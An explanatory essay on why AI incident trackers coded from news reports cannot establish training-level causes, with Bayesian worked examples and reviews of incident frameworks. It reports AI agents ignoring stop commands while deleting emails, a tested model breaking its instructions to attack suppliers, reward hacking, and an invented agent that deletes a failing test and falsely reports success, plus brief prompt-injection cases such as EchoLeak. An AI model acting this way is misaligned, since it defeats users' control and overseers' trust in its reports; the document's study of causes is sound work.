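# Why AI incident records coded from press reports cannot show training-level causes

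## How AI incident trackers work and where the causes of a failure can lie

An AI incident tracker is a public database of reports of harm, or near-harm, involving AI systems. Most of the reports are news stories; others are complaints that members of the public have posted or filed. To code an incident, a person or a language model reads the reports about it and assigns it to categories, such as the type of harm or the kind of failure. One category is misalignment, which means, roughly, that a system pursued something other than what the people responsible for it wanted. How far news stories can support that label depends on what the trackers collect and on how many possible starting points a failure has.

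In February 2026, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, and carried on after she told it to stop. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a user's own accounts and files. A short news item would contain little more than this. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1542, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups it with other cases of AI systems acting on accounts, money and infrastructure.

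A reader of such an item does not learn which language model, or which version of it, was running inside OpenClaw. The reader also does not learn how Yue worded the task, what other text the model had in its context, or whether her stop commands reached the model before it finished. It is even harder to learn from the item what the model's developer rewarded during training. Each missing fact corresponds to a different possible explanation of the event.

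### Where the trackers get their reports

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began as an attempt to copy aviation's incident database. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) described an archive of more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press. One incident often has several reports; the entry on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes had 18. Aviation's database indexes flight logs and the findings of expert investigators, but an AIID entry contains only what someone has made public.

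McGregor's original definition of an incident covered real harm that an AI system had brought about, as well as near misses. The current definition, from Atherton and McGregor's (2026) *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, is more careful. It covers an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system plays a part. To decide whether the system played a part, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. This test can establish that the system was among the causes, but not what inside the system led to the harm. Atherton and McGregor also tell researchers not to read an incident's title as a finding of technical causation.

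Human editors write the entries. To establish an incident, they prefer a primary public document, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's disclosure, then independent reporting, then specialised or local sources. They accept a first-hand social media post when there is no other direct evidence. The editors write a description of about 500 characters and fill in four fields: who built the system, who deployed it, who was harmed, and which systems were involved. None of these fields records why the system behaved as it did, and under the guide, editors should leave out technical claims that the sources do not establish.

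By the end of July 2026 the newest entry was number 1618, and Atherton counts 148 new entries since the start of May in his roundup. He warns against reading clusters among them as rates. For example, there is a large group from Kosovo because he searched the local press there for older cases. Under the guide, a benchmark failure or a model error that stays inside testing does not normally count as an incident, and a paper that demonstrates a vulnerability counts as an "issue". Experiments in which researchers planted the fault themselves, and so know the cause, will therefore usually fall outside the incident collection.

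The AIID records causes through separate classification schemes that it hosts alongside the entries. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody had applied any of these schemes to the whole database. The MIT AI Incident Tracker attempts something similar with a pipeline of language models, which reads the AIID's reports and classifies 1,600 incidents by risk, cause and severity of harm, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page. Its causal fields record whether a human or an AI was the source, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The team has spot-checked the results but has not completed a systematic validation. The tracker collects no reports of its own, so it inherits any gap in the AIID's reports.

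The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, runs a much larger and more automated operation. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The list of harms covers health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities and the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard, so a worrying laboratory test can get an entry here that the AIID would not give it. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the procedure in use since November 2024:

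1. A news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events.
2. A small language model discards events that seem to have nothing to do with AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards.
3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label among them decides the label of the event.
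4. Another model writes the title, the summary, the type of harm and other details from three articles, which the monitor picks by the ranking of their outlets.

The methodology page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives two figures for new entries, about 10 a day and about 30 a day. The monitor's public listing grew from about 15,355 entries in late May 2026 to about 17,991 at the start of October, or roughly 20 a day.

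The summaries can miss causes that come out late, because the monitor gathers articles for four days after an event and the models write the summary when the entry first goes up. If a company explains a month later that a faulty update was to blame, that summary won't include the explanation, and the OECD notes that late articles are likely to become a separate event. The monitor can also merge separate events. One OECD entry puts a test on a simulated network in the United Kingdom and real breaches of Canadian government services under a single title.

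AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019. According to the OECD's catalogue entry on the *AIAAIC Repository*, it started as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is now an open public resource. Anyone can submit a case, which AIAAIC checks against its own criteria. Sidhu and colleagues report that its definition of an incident covers sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC particularly asks for cases in which a system's opacity seems to have contributed to the problem.

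Researchers often prefer the AIID and AIAAIC, the two databases with human reviewers. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) combined them to assemble 499 incidents and left out the OECD's monitor, partly because its curation is automatic. Human review improves the selection and wording of entries, but it cannot add facts that nobody has published.

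### Where a failure can begin

A language model goes through several stages of development before people use it, and a failure can originate in any of them. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The model learns to continue the kinds of text that are common in the collection, including falsehoods, prejudices and fiction about disobedient machines. It can therefore pick up an unwanted tendency from documents that nobody chose for that purpose.

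Reward-based training usually follows. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades each attempt, and training makes the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. The score, called the reward signal, may come from human raters, from a second model trained to predict what raters prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Problems arise when the score favours something the developer did not want, or when the practice tasks leave out situations that real users will create. Faults in the data, the reward signal or the learning method are training-level causes.

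Anything added to a model after training can be a deployment-level cause of a failure. An operator, the person or firm that deploys a model built by someone else, writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before any user speaks. An instruction to complete every task without asking questions might be enough to make an agent continue despite objections. Scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's inputs, runs its tools and handles its outputs, can also be a cause. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so scaffolding often shortens a long history and can drop a user's instruction.

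Tools and permissions determine how much harm a mistake does. Atherton's roundup includes a Meta support chatbot that reportedly enabled takeovers of high-profile Instagram accounts; a bot with no power over accounts could presumably have been tricked in the same way without much harm. Finally, the cause can lie in text that users or outsiders supply. In Incident 1556, an X user reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. In Incident 1497, a petition to a Brazilian labour court contained hidden text that reportedly tried to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read.

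The records that would reveal a fault are as scattered as the faults.

| Layer | Record that would reveal a fault there | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The documents and the filters applied to them | Developer |
| Reward-based training | The reward signal, the practice tasks, earlier versions of the model | Developer |
| System prompt | The text in force on the day | Operator, and the developer if it adds instructions of its own |
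| Scaffolding | The code, and the exact inputs it sent to the model | Whoever ran it; open-source code is public, the log of a run is not |
| Tools | The permissions, and a log of each action | Operator, user or the tool's provider |
| Use and outside content | The conversation, and any documents the model read | User, and often the operator |

Sidhu and colleagues likewise note that no single organisation can see all the warning signs, and that a deployer may be unable to monitor the text that users bring with them. They also summarise a framework by Ezell and colleagues for investigating AI agents, which separates underlying factors, such as training data or tool access, from the agent's own misstep, such as misreading a request. The separation is useful because the same misstep can originate in any row of the table. An agent may misread a request because of poor training, a truncated history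 or ambiguous wording from the user.

### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

In misuse, a person intentionally uses an AI system to do harm, and the system may work exactly as its developer designed it. In a malfunction, the system fails at its task through error or lack of ability. In misalignment, the system is able to do what its developer, operator and user intend but acts toward a different goal. An agent that deletes the wrong emails because it confuses two dates has malfunctioned. If it understood an order to stop and kept deleting, misalignment is a possible explanation.

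The trackers' categories do not separate malfunction from misalignment. Atherton and McGregor suggest three overlapping lenses to AIID editors: misuse, failure and security. Their "failure" is harmful conduct "contrary to the intended task or reasonable expectations", which covers both. The OECD's definition includes "malfunction" but has no separate term for a capable system with the wrong aim. One OECD entry concerns simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, by the UK AI Security Institute. The model attacked targets through their software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, although its instructions ruled this out. The entry's machine-written rationale describes the conduct as "indicating malfunction or misuse". Misuse fits poorly, because no tester had asked for the attacks, and the tests alone do not show whether the model misunderstood its limits or disregarded them.

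### Three claims that "misalignment" can make

Even careful writers can use "misalignment" to make claims of very different strength. Yue's emails can illustrate each of these claims.

The behavioural claim is that the system, on one occasion, acted against the instructions and intentions in force. In Incident 1542, the claim is that the agent kept trying to delete emails after Yue had told it to stop. Checking this requires the wording of her instructions and a log of what the agent did and when. If the scaffolding had held her messages back until the model finished a batch of deletions, the claim would still be true of the system as a whole, even though the model had not yet received the order it seemed to disobey.

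The dispositional claim is that a given model version tends to act this way across situations, in this case that the model inside OpenClaw tends to ignore stop commands. One incident cannot establish this, because a model's output varies from run to run and this run had its own prompt, history and tools. Somebody would have to test the same version many times while varying those things. That version may be hard to find, since, as Atherton and McGregor point out, a product may change substantially while keeping its brand name. Even if the claim is true, it may not explain the incident, because the model might have received no stop command on that day in February.

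The training-origin claim is that a particular feature of training produced the tendency, for example that the model ignores stop commands because its developer rewarded it for finishing chores. Repeated tests of the finished model can show that it has the tendency, but not where the tendency came from. Showing the origin requires the training records or, better, a comparison with a model that the developer trained in the same way except for the suspected feature.

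### Two training faults that produce the same conduct

A training fault involving rewards can take two forms. In reward misspecification, the reward signal favoured the unwanted behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward signal was right, but the model learned a different goal that also fitted the signal during training.

Suppose the developer of the model in Yue's case had trained it on office chores, including clearing inboxes. In one version, the reward is misspecified: the scoring program counts deleted emails and ignores the user's messages. In some practice tasks, the user changes their mind halfway through. Attempts that carry on delete more emails and so score higher than attempts that stop, and training strengthens carrying on.

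In another version, the scoring program checks whether the result matches what the user wants at the end, so R(stop) > R(carry on) whenever a user withdraws a request. But no user withdraws a request in the practice tasks, so "finish the chore as first described" and "do what the user wants now" always lead to the same actions and the same score. If the model learns to finish the chore as first described, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation, it will look perfectly trained until a real user tells it to stop.

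The agent would treat Yue the same way in both stories. Only the reward signal and the repair differ, since the developer would have to change the scoring program in one case and add practice tasks in which users change their minds in the other. In a case between the two, the scoring program ignores the user's messages, but no practice user ever changes their mind. The signal was right if judged by the scores it actually gave, which makes the fault goal misgeneralisation, but wrong if judged by the scores it would have given had a practice user changed their mind. A developer that has kept the scoring program and the practice tasks can work out which description fits, but an outsider who sees only the agent's conduct cannot.

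## Which causes a written account can tell apart

A news story about an AI failure mostly describes what the system did, whom it harmed, and sometimes what the company said afterwards. A coder who wants to record a cause has to infer it from these details. This works only if different causes would have led to different stories, and many would not have.

### From conduct back to cause

The argument has three steps:

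1. A report describes what a system did on one occasion, or on a few.
2. Different training histories and different prompts can lead a model to do the same thing.
3. The report therefore cannot show which history or prompt was at work, unless it also contains a fact that one of them makes more likely than the others do.

Experiments support step 2. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers gave small language models harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military conversation, by several training methods and also by a prompt instruction alone. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, made most of their models more prone to cheat on tasks by training them on documents that only discussed cheating. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) makes a similar point about models that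 act anxious. A model may do so because it was told to play an anxious person, was trained on examples, or was rewarded for the behaviour in training. Which other explanations remain open depends on which of these happened.

Statisticians treat this as a question of identifiability. An effect is identifiable if the data and openly stated assumptions together allow only one answer. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who measures the quality of a model's answers with an automatic judge that favours long ones. Without unbiased human ratings, judging more answers only makes the biased estimate more precise. Similarly, another hundred reports of agents deleting files would make it more certain that agents delete files, but might provide no evidence about why.

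Frauen and colleagues also consider whether an observer can infer from a model's behaviour which reward function produced it. They think this is generally difficult, because several reward functions can lead to the same outputs. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes two reasons for the difficulty. Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. For example, doubling every score leaves the best course of action unchanged. Other differences would affect behaviour, but only in situations the agent has not yet met. More varied observations help with this second difficulty, but a single incident offers very little variety.

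*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an agent's behaviour also lets an observer infer only part of its "world model", its picture of how its surroundings work. An agent might delete a file because it has the wrong goal, or because it has the right goal but wrongly believes that nobody needs the file.

Bayes' rule states exactly when a report can help:

P(cause | report) ∝ P(cause) × P(report | cause)

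The probability of a cause after reading a report depends on how probable the cause seemed beforehand and on its likelihood, P(report | cause), which is how probable the report would be if that were the cause. If two causes have the same likelihood, reading the report does not change the ratio between their probabilities. To tell them apart, a coder needs a reported fact that is more probable under one cause than under the other.

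### A worked example: the deleted test

Suppose a newspaper reports that a company asked a coding agent to repair a program. One of the tests, short scripts that check whether the program works, was failing. The agent deleted it and said that all the tests now passed. The example and its numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Consider four possible causes:

- **Reward (R):** training scored the model on whether tests passed, and a deleted test cannot fail.
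- **Data (D):** the model copied the habit from pretraining documents in which programmers remove troublesome tests.
- **Prompt (P):** the operator's system prompt demanded a clean set of tests at any cost.
- **Scaffolding (S):** the code around the model cut out the failure message, so the model treated the test as leftover clutter.

Before reading the story, a coder gives each cause a probability of 0.25. The likelihood of the story is about 0.8 under reward, data or prompt. It is lower under scaffolding, at 0.6, because a model that saw no failure would have had less reason to touch the test. Multiplying gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for each of the first three causes and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for scaffolding. Dividing each by their total, 0.75, gives new probabilities of 0.27 for each of the first three and 0.20 for scaffolding.

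The operator then publishes its system prompt, which contains no demand for a clean set of tests. This would be surprising if the prompt were the cause, but the operator might have changed the text after the incident. Later, someone releases a log of the agent's actions, which shows that the agent had opened and read the failure message.

| | Reward | Data | Prompt | Scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
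| Probability at the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood of the news story | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Probability after the story** | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of a published prompt with no such demand | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| **Probability after the prompt** | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Likelihood of a log showing that the agent read the failure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
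| **Probability after the log** | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than 1.)

The story alone barely changes the coder's view. The prompt and the log change it a great deal, and together they leave about a 95% chance that the cause lies in training. But reward and data remain equally probable, at 0.48 each. The evidence at every stage was equally likely under either cause, so more evidence of the same kind could not separate them.

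The tie also means that a coder who chooses between reward and data is relying on an earlier opinion. Suppose another coder had started with probabilities of 0.4 for reward, 0.1 for data and 0.25 for each of the other two causes. The same evidence would raise reward to 0.76 and data to 0.19, leaving reward four times as likely as data, as it was at the start. Nothing in the story, the prompt or the log favours reward over data, so the 76% is not a finding that reward, rather than data, was the cause.

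Training records could help distinguish the two causes, for example if they showed that practice attempts which deleted tests had received high scores. Comparing model versions could also help. Suppose the developer had kept a copy of the model from before reward-based training, and this copy almost never deleted tests. If the probability of that result is 0.8 under the reward explanation and 0.1 under the data explanation, the odds move from even to eight to one in favour of reward.

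The example assumes that only one of the four causes was at work, but real cases may involve several. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates a mostly harmless fault, in which the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI traced the fault to a reward signal that favoured such metaphors, but it also found many of the creature words in the data it used to fine-tune a later model, and it describes a loop in which rewarded outputs become training data. A coder would need to be able to record both reward and data as causes in a case like this.

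### What press reports can support

Some distinctions are much easier to draw from news stories than others.

| Distinction | Do press reports support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human misuse or not | Supported | Stories usually cover what a person asked for and did with the result, often with a court or police source |
| Which product | Supported | The product's name is normally in the story, though the model inside it may not be |
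| Prompt or model | Sometimes supported | The story must include the prompt, a company's admission, or a test without the prompt |
| Capability error or knowing violation | Sometimes supported | The story must show that the system had received the relevant instruction and could have followed it |
| Data or reward | Unsupported | Both can lead to the same conduct, and the developer holds the training records |
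| Misspecification or misgeneralisation | Unsupported | The answer depends on what the reward signal favoured, which conduct does not reveal |

Even the supported distinctions have exceptions. A hidden prompt injection is misuse, but if nobody notices it, the incident will look like a malfunction in the press. Identifying the product can also leave out its components. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with listed companies' disclosures to investors, and its main analysis links each incident to the system's provider and deployer but not to the provider of a component such as a general-purpose model. A short news item on Summer Yue's emails, for example, would name OpenClaw but not the model.

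Whether reporters can tell if the prompt or the model was at fault depends on what becomes public after the incident. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that a change to the system prompt had directed Grok to respond in a specific way on a political topic, so reporters could name the prompt as a cause. Without that statement, the conversations would also have been consistent with a fault in training.

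To separate a capability error from a knowing violation, an observer has to know what the system could do and what information it had. "Knowing" here means only that the system had correctly processed an instruction and acted against it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully past obstacles and followed the bot from one penalty to the next, although it received those penalties as input. A report that "the agent did not visit the spheres in order" would fit both failures, and a reader would need to know the agent's route to tell them apart.

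Shah and colleagues reserve "goal misgeneralisation" for failures in which the model acts skilfully. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if someone can quickly get it to do the task well, through better prompts or a little extra training. A journalist can sometimes find evidence of this capability, such as the same system following the same instruction the day before. Otherwise, someone has to prompt or train the model itself to find out.

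Shah and colleagues distinguish misspecification from misgeneralisation using three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers wish for, the design objective is the scoring procedure they actually build, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. Misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and misgeneralisation is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. A press report contains a small sample of the revealed objective, and the ideal objective is often easy to guess, but the report leaves out the design objective, which is part of both definitions.

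Even published research may not show which fault caused a model's behaviour. Shah and colleagues examined a case in which InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. One explanation is that its training contained few harmful questions, so giving an informative answer had always fitted the reward, which would be misgeneralisation. But OpenAI's paper on the model noted that the people rating answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. That would be a fault in the reward signal. Shah and colleagues asked one of the model's authors, who guessed that the ratings had been noisy, with some raters preferring harmful answers and others not. They concluded that it was still unclear whether this was goal misgeneralisation. A coder working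 from a news story would have had little more than the grocery-store answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two faults can also occur together.

News stories can still suggest candidate causes. Sidhu and colleagues mention work by Simon Mylius in which language models read incident reports and infer possible causes for a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a failure could have happened. Frauen and colleagues recommend something similar for reward functions. When more than one reward function fits the behaviour, they recommend that researchers describe the whole set that fits. An incident entry could likewise list "reward or data", which would be more accurate than choosing one.

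Occasionally the public record is detailed enough to support further conclusions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) discusses a 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The study drew broad and detailed lessons from a range of public reports, only some of which were media stories. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database have no comparable reports. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who edit the database, reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) and concluded that some uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable, including about causes and technical details.

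### Which records would reveal which cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. Their framework has three categories:

- **System factors** are choices in an agent's development and design that stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
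- **Contextual factors** are the conditions of a particular use: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it took in, such as a web page with hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent carried out the task. The agent may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a sound choice incorrectly.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain, closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe observable conduct and imply nothing about a human-like mind. One failure can fall into all three categories. If an agent sends private data to a stranger after reading a malicious web page, poor filtering would be a system factor, the page would be a contextual factor, and mistaking the page's text for a user's request would be a cognitive error.

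The framework then matches each category to the records that could reveal it.

| Record | What it can help to reveal |
|---|---|
| System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs, and artefacts such as code | System factors |
| User prompts, outside text that the agent read, and information about its tools | Contextual factors |
| The model's reasoning traces, its responses and actions, and timestamps and identifiers | All three |
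| The exact version and settings, and access to the model itself | All three, mainly because investigators can re-run the incident |

Reasoning traces, the intermediate text that many models write before they answer or act, are especially useful for telling a capability error from a knowing violation, since a trace may contain a false assumption or an explicit plan to cheat. Ezell and colleagues caution that a trace does not always match the process that led to the action.

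The framework gives a coder a good list of things to ask for, but its label "system factor" is too broad to settle where a fault began. As Ezell and colleagues note, it covers both training-level causes, such as training data and learning methods, and deployment-level causes, such as the system prompt and scaffolding. They also accept that some faults fit more than one category, and suggest that an analyst might file a misspecified reward under either system or context, depending on which repair the analyst is considering. This flexibility suits an investigator who wants to prevent a repeat, but it could lead two coders to count the same cause differently.

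Ezell and colleagues could identify only some of the causes of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, from public information. Security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the email was the contextual trigger and that the scaffolding had failed to filter it or block the harmful output. They could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. That would have required activity logs, reasoning traces and documentation of Copilot's defences. EchoLeak was relatively well documented for a security flaw, because researchers had found it deliberately and reported it to Microsoft.

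Ezell and colleagues conclude that public databases such as the AIID cannot be used for "context-specific root cause analysis", because they lack logs, system details and information about tools. They cite the AIID's entry on Luda, a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. Coders, who can mark a cause as "known" or "potential", gave the technical cause as "distributional bias". With more information, an investigator could ask more precise questions, such as whether the instructions to human raters had led to biased feedback. Ezell and colleagues also use an example from the AIID's editors, in which the same autonomous vehicle was in two accidents with similar harms. One began with unexpected braking and the other with a misread stop sign, but a classification without that context might list the same harm and technical cause for both.

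### How far outsiders can narrow the causes

The argument so far applies to one report or a few. Outsiders often have more evidence than that, and four other kinds can rule out some causes without the developer's help.

**Many similar reports.** If many users describe the same fault, a single odd prompt or unlucky run is a less likely cause. In the invented example, suppose ten independent stories described agents deleting tests and all ten had the same cause. The probability of scaffolding would drop from 0.25 to about 0.02, but reward, data and prompt would be equally likely, at about 0.33 each.

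Ten stories may also contain much less evidence than they seem to. Newspapers copy each other, and the OECD's monitor can turn late articles into separate entries. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), these separate entries are likely to have a real effect on its counts. If all ten stories describe the same event, a coder should count them as roughly one. Counts also don't give rates. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company it studied except Alphabet, but notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

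**Sudden onset after an update.** A fault that appears the week after a new model comes out probably has something to do with the update. The evidence is stronger if the operator's prompt and scaffolding are public and did not change. But companies often change several things at once. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became excessively flattering, and OpenAI could only suggest that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination. Grok's fixation on South Africa also began suddenly, and its cause was an edit to the system prompt. Timing can therefore identify the release in which a fault appeared, but not which part of the release caused it.

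The goblins are a useful test because OpenAI later published what it found. According to OpenAI, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and both the company and its users noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select and which had its own system prompt, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". OpenAI found that the prompt explained part of the pattern, but that mentions had also risen by nearly the same proportion during training in samples without the prompt. An outsider with only the usage figures might reasonably have blamed the prompt. OpenAI identified the reward signal by comparing the scores for outputs with and without creature words on the same tasks, which no outsider could have done.

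If one model misbehaves in the same way in a bank's chatbot, a travel agent's booking tool and a programmer's editor, the fault probably lies in the model. Different operators usually write their own system prompts and scaffolding, so three operators would otherwise have had to make the same mistake independently. But the operators may share more than the model, for instance if they all build on the same open-source scaffolding. The reports may also not say which model each product was running, as with OpenClaw, in which case nobody can tell that the products share one.

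This evidence can show that the cause lies in training, but not where in training. Finding the same fault in models from several developers does not show where either, because the developers may have trained on much of the same public text and may also have rewarded their models in similar ways.

An outsider's most powerful test is to give the same input to the same model again. Many developers sell access to their models through an API, and Ezell and colleagues note that a request sent this way may carry no system prompt. A researcher can therefore try the task without the operator's prompt, and with scaffolding that passes on every error message in full. If the agent still deletes the test, neither the operator's prompt nor the original scaffolding is needed to explain the deletion. Repeating the trial many times with variations also provides evidence about the dispositional claim.

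Sometimes a published prompt gives outsiders a clue before anyone runs a test. The instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, told the model not to talk about goblins. The day before OpenAI explained why the model mentioned them, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick reasoned that system prompts are usually minimal, so "I assume it would otherwise mention goblins a lot", as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes him. He was right about the tendency, but he could not have learned from the prompt alone that a reward signal caused it.

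A re-run counts against a report only if it closely matches the original. An outsider needs the exact wording of the prompt, the earlier conversation and any documents the model had read, and incident reports seldom include all of these. Even a close re-run can miss a rare fault by chance. If a model deletes tests in 1% of attempts, ten attempts will include no deletions about 90% of the time. It would take roughly 300 attempts to reduce the chance of missing the fault to 5%.

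Even a perfect re-run of an incident usually can't show whether reward or training data caused the behavior, because it only produces more of the same behavior. If the developer has published everything about the model, a researcher could in principle search the data for the suspected habit, or retrain the model without the suspected feature. *The Model Organism Lottery* used one such model, OLMo2-1B, whose entire training pipeline and data are public. Incidents in the news more often involve commercial products whose training data and reward signals are secret.

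Investigators cannot re-run an incident once the developer withdraws the model version. Ezell and colleagues specify that reconstructing an incident requires the same version and the same runtime environment. A newer version is a poor substitute because the developer may have removed the fault. Good behavior from the newer version is about equally likely whether the original fault came from reward, data, prompt or scaffolding, so it cannot separate these causes. If the newer version behaves badly, it may do so for a different reason. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, more than a month before it published its explanation, so readers could no longer select the personality to check the 66.7% figure.

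Copies of openly released models survive such a withdrawal, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep running it. For other models, the remaining evidence is whatever the developer has stored, which it may not keep for long. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which the companies kept no such records unless the law required it.

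## What coders have recorded about causes from press reports

Although press reports contain little about how AI systems work internally, coders have entered causes for hundreds of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Human experts inferred some of these technical causes for the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy. A language model entered many more in the causal fields of the MIT AI Incident Tracker.

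### How experts infer a technical cause

In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed GMF for reports that leave out technical detail. They accept that outsiders rarely know the exact cause of an AI incident, but argue that experts can often work out a likely one from the facts reporters include.

GMF has three sets of labels. Goals describe what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition. Methods describe the technology inside it, such as a particular type of neural network. Failure causes are the technical reasons for the harm, such as "distributional bias". Pittaras and McGregor expect a coder to know the goal almost always and the method in many cases, but to need expert analysis for the cause. The procedure therefore starts with the goal:

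1. Read the reports and label the system's goal.
2. Retrieve earlier incidents in the database that have the same goal, with the methods that coders recorded for them.
3. Gather what specialists know about systems of this kind.
4. Label the likely methods, using everything collected so far.
5. Search the database again, this time for incidents with the same methods.
6. Label the likely failure causes, using the reports, the new labels, the causes recorded for similar incidents and expert knowledge.

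The coder links each label to a passage in the reports, explains the choice in a comment where necessary, and marks the label "known" if it almost certainly applies or "potential" if it probably does. Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the procedure with Incident 72, which involved a translation system. The system's goal was obvious from the reports, and the coder could then look up other translation failures and ask experts about the usual weaknesses of translation models.

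After the first step, the coder mostly learns about similar systems, not the one that failed. In terms of Bayes' rule, this changes P(cause), the probability of a cause before reading the report, but not P(report | cause). Pittaras and McGregor likewise call the labels on earlier incidents "informative priors". The method can work well if someone has established the earlier causes. If investigators had traced nine out of ten translation failures to a shortage of training text, a coder could reasonably suspect the same cause in an eleventh. If those nine labels were guesses, the coder would have much less reason to suspect it.

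### What the cause labels contain

Pittaras and McGregor first applied GMF to 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time. The coders were researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise. They marked 48.68% of their labels as known and 51.32% as potential, and assigned an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes per incident.

The percentages pool goal, method and cause labels, so they don't show that the experts knew about half of the causes. The averages imply about 49 goal labels, 100 method labels and 155 cause labels, or 304 in total, of which about 148 were known. Those 148 could have been all goals and methods, or they could have included almost every cause.

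The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page now gives separate counts for causes. The table shows the five most common labels at each level of confidence, and an incident can have several labels.

| "Known" failure cause | Incidents | "Potential" failure cause | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
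| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalisation failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

The columns add up to 232 known labels and 110 potential ones. Outsiders seldom know the causes of an AI failure, but much of the coders' confidence comes from labels that describe something a reader can observe. If a chatbot gives people false medical advice, for example, a coder can be nearly certain that it can generate misinformation, but that label describes the failure without explaining its origin. The potential column contains more labels about how developers built the system. "Limited dataset" and "incomplete data attribute capture" concern its data, and "underfitting" usually means that a model has not learned the patterns in its training data well enough.

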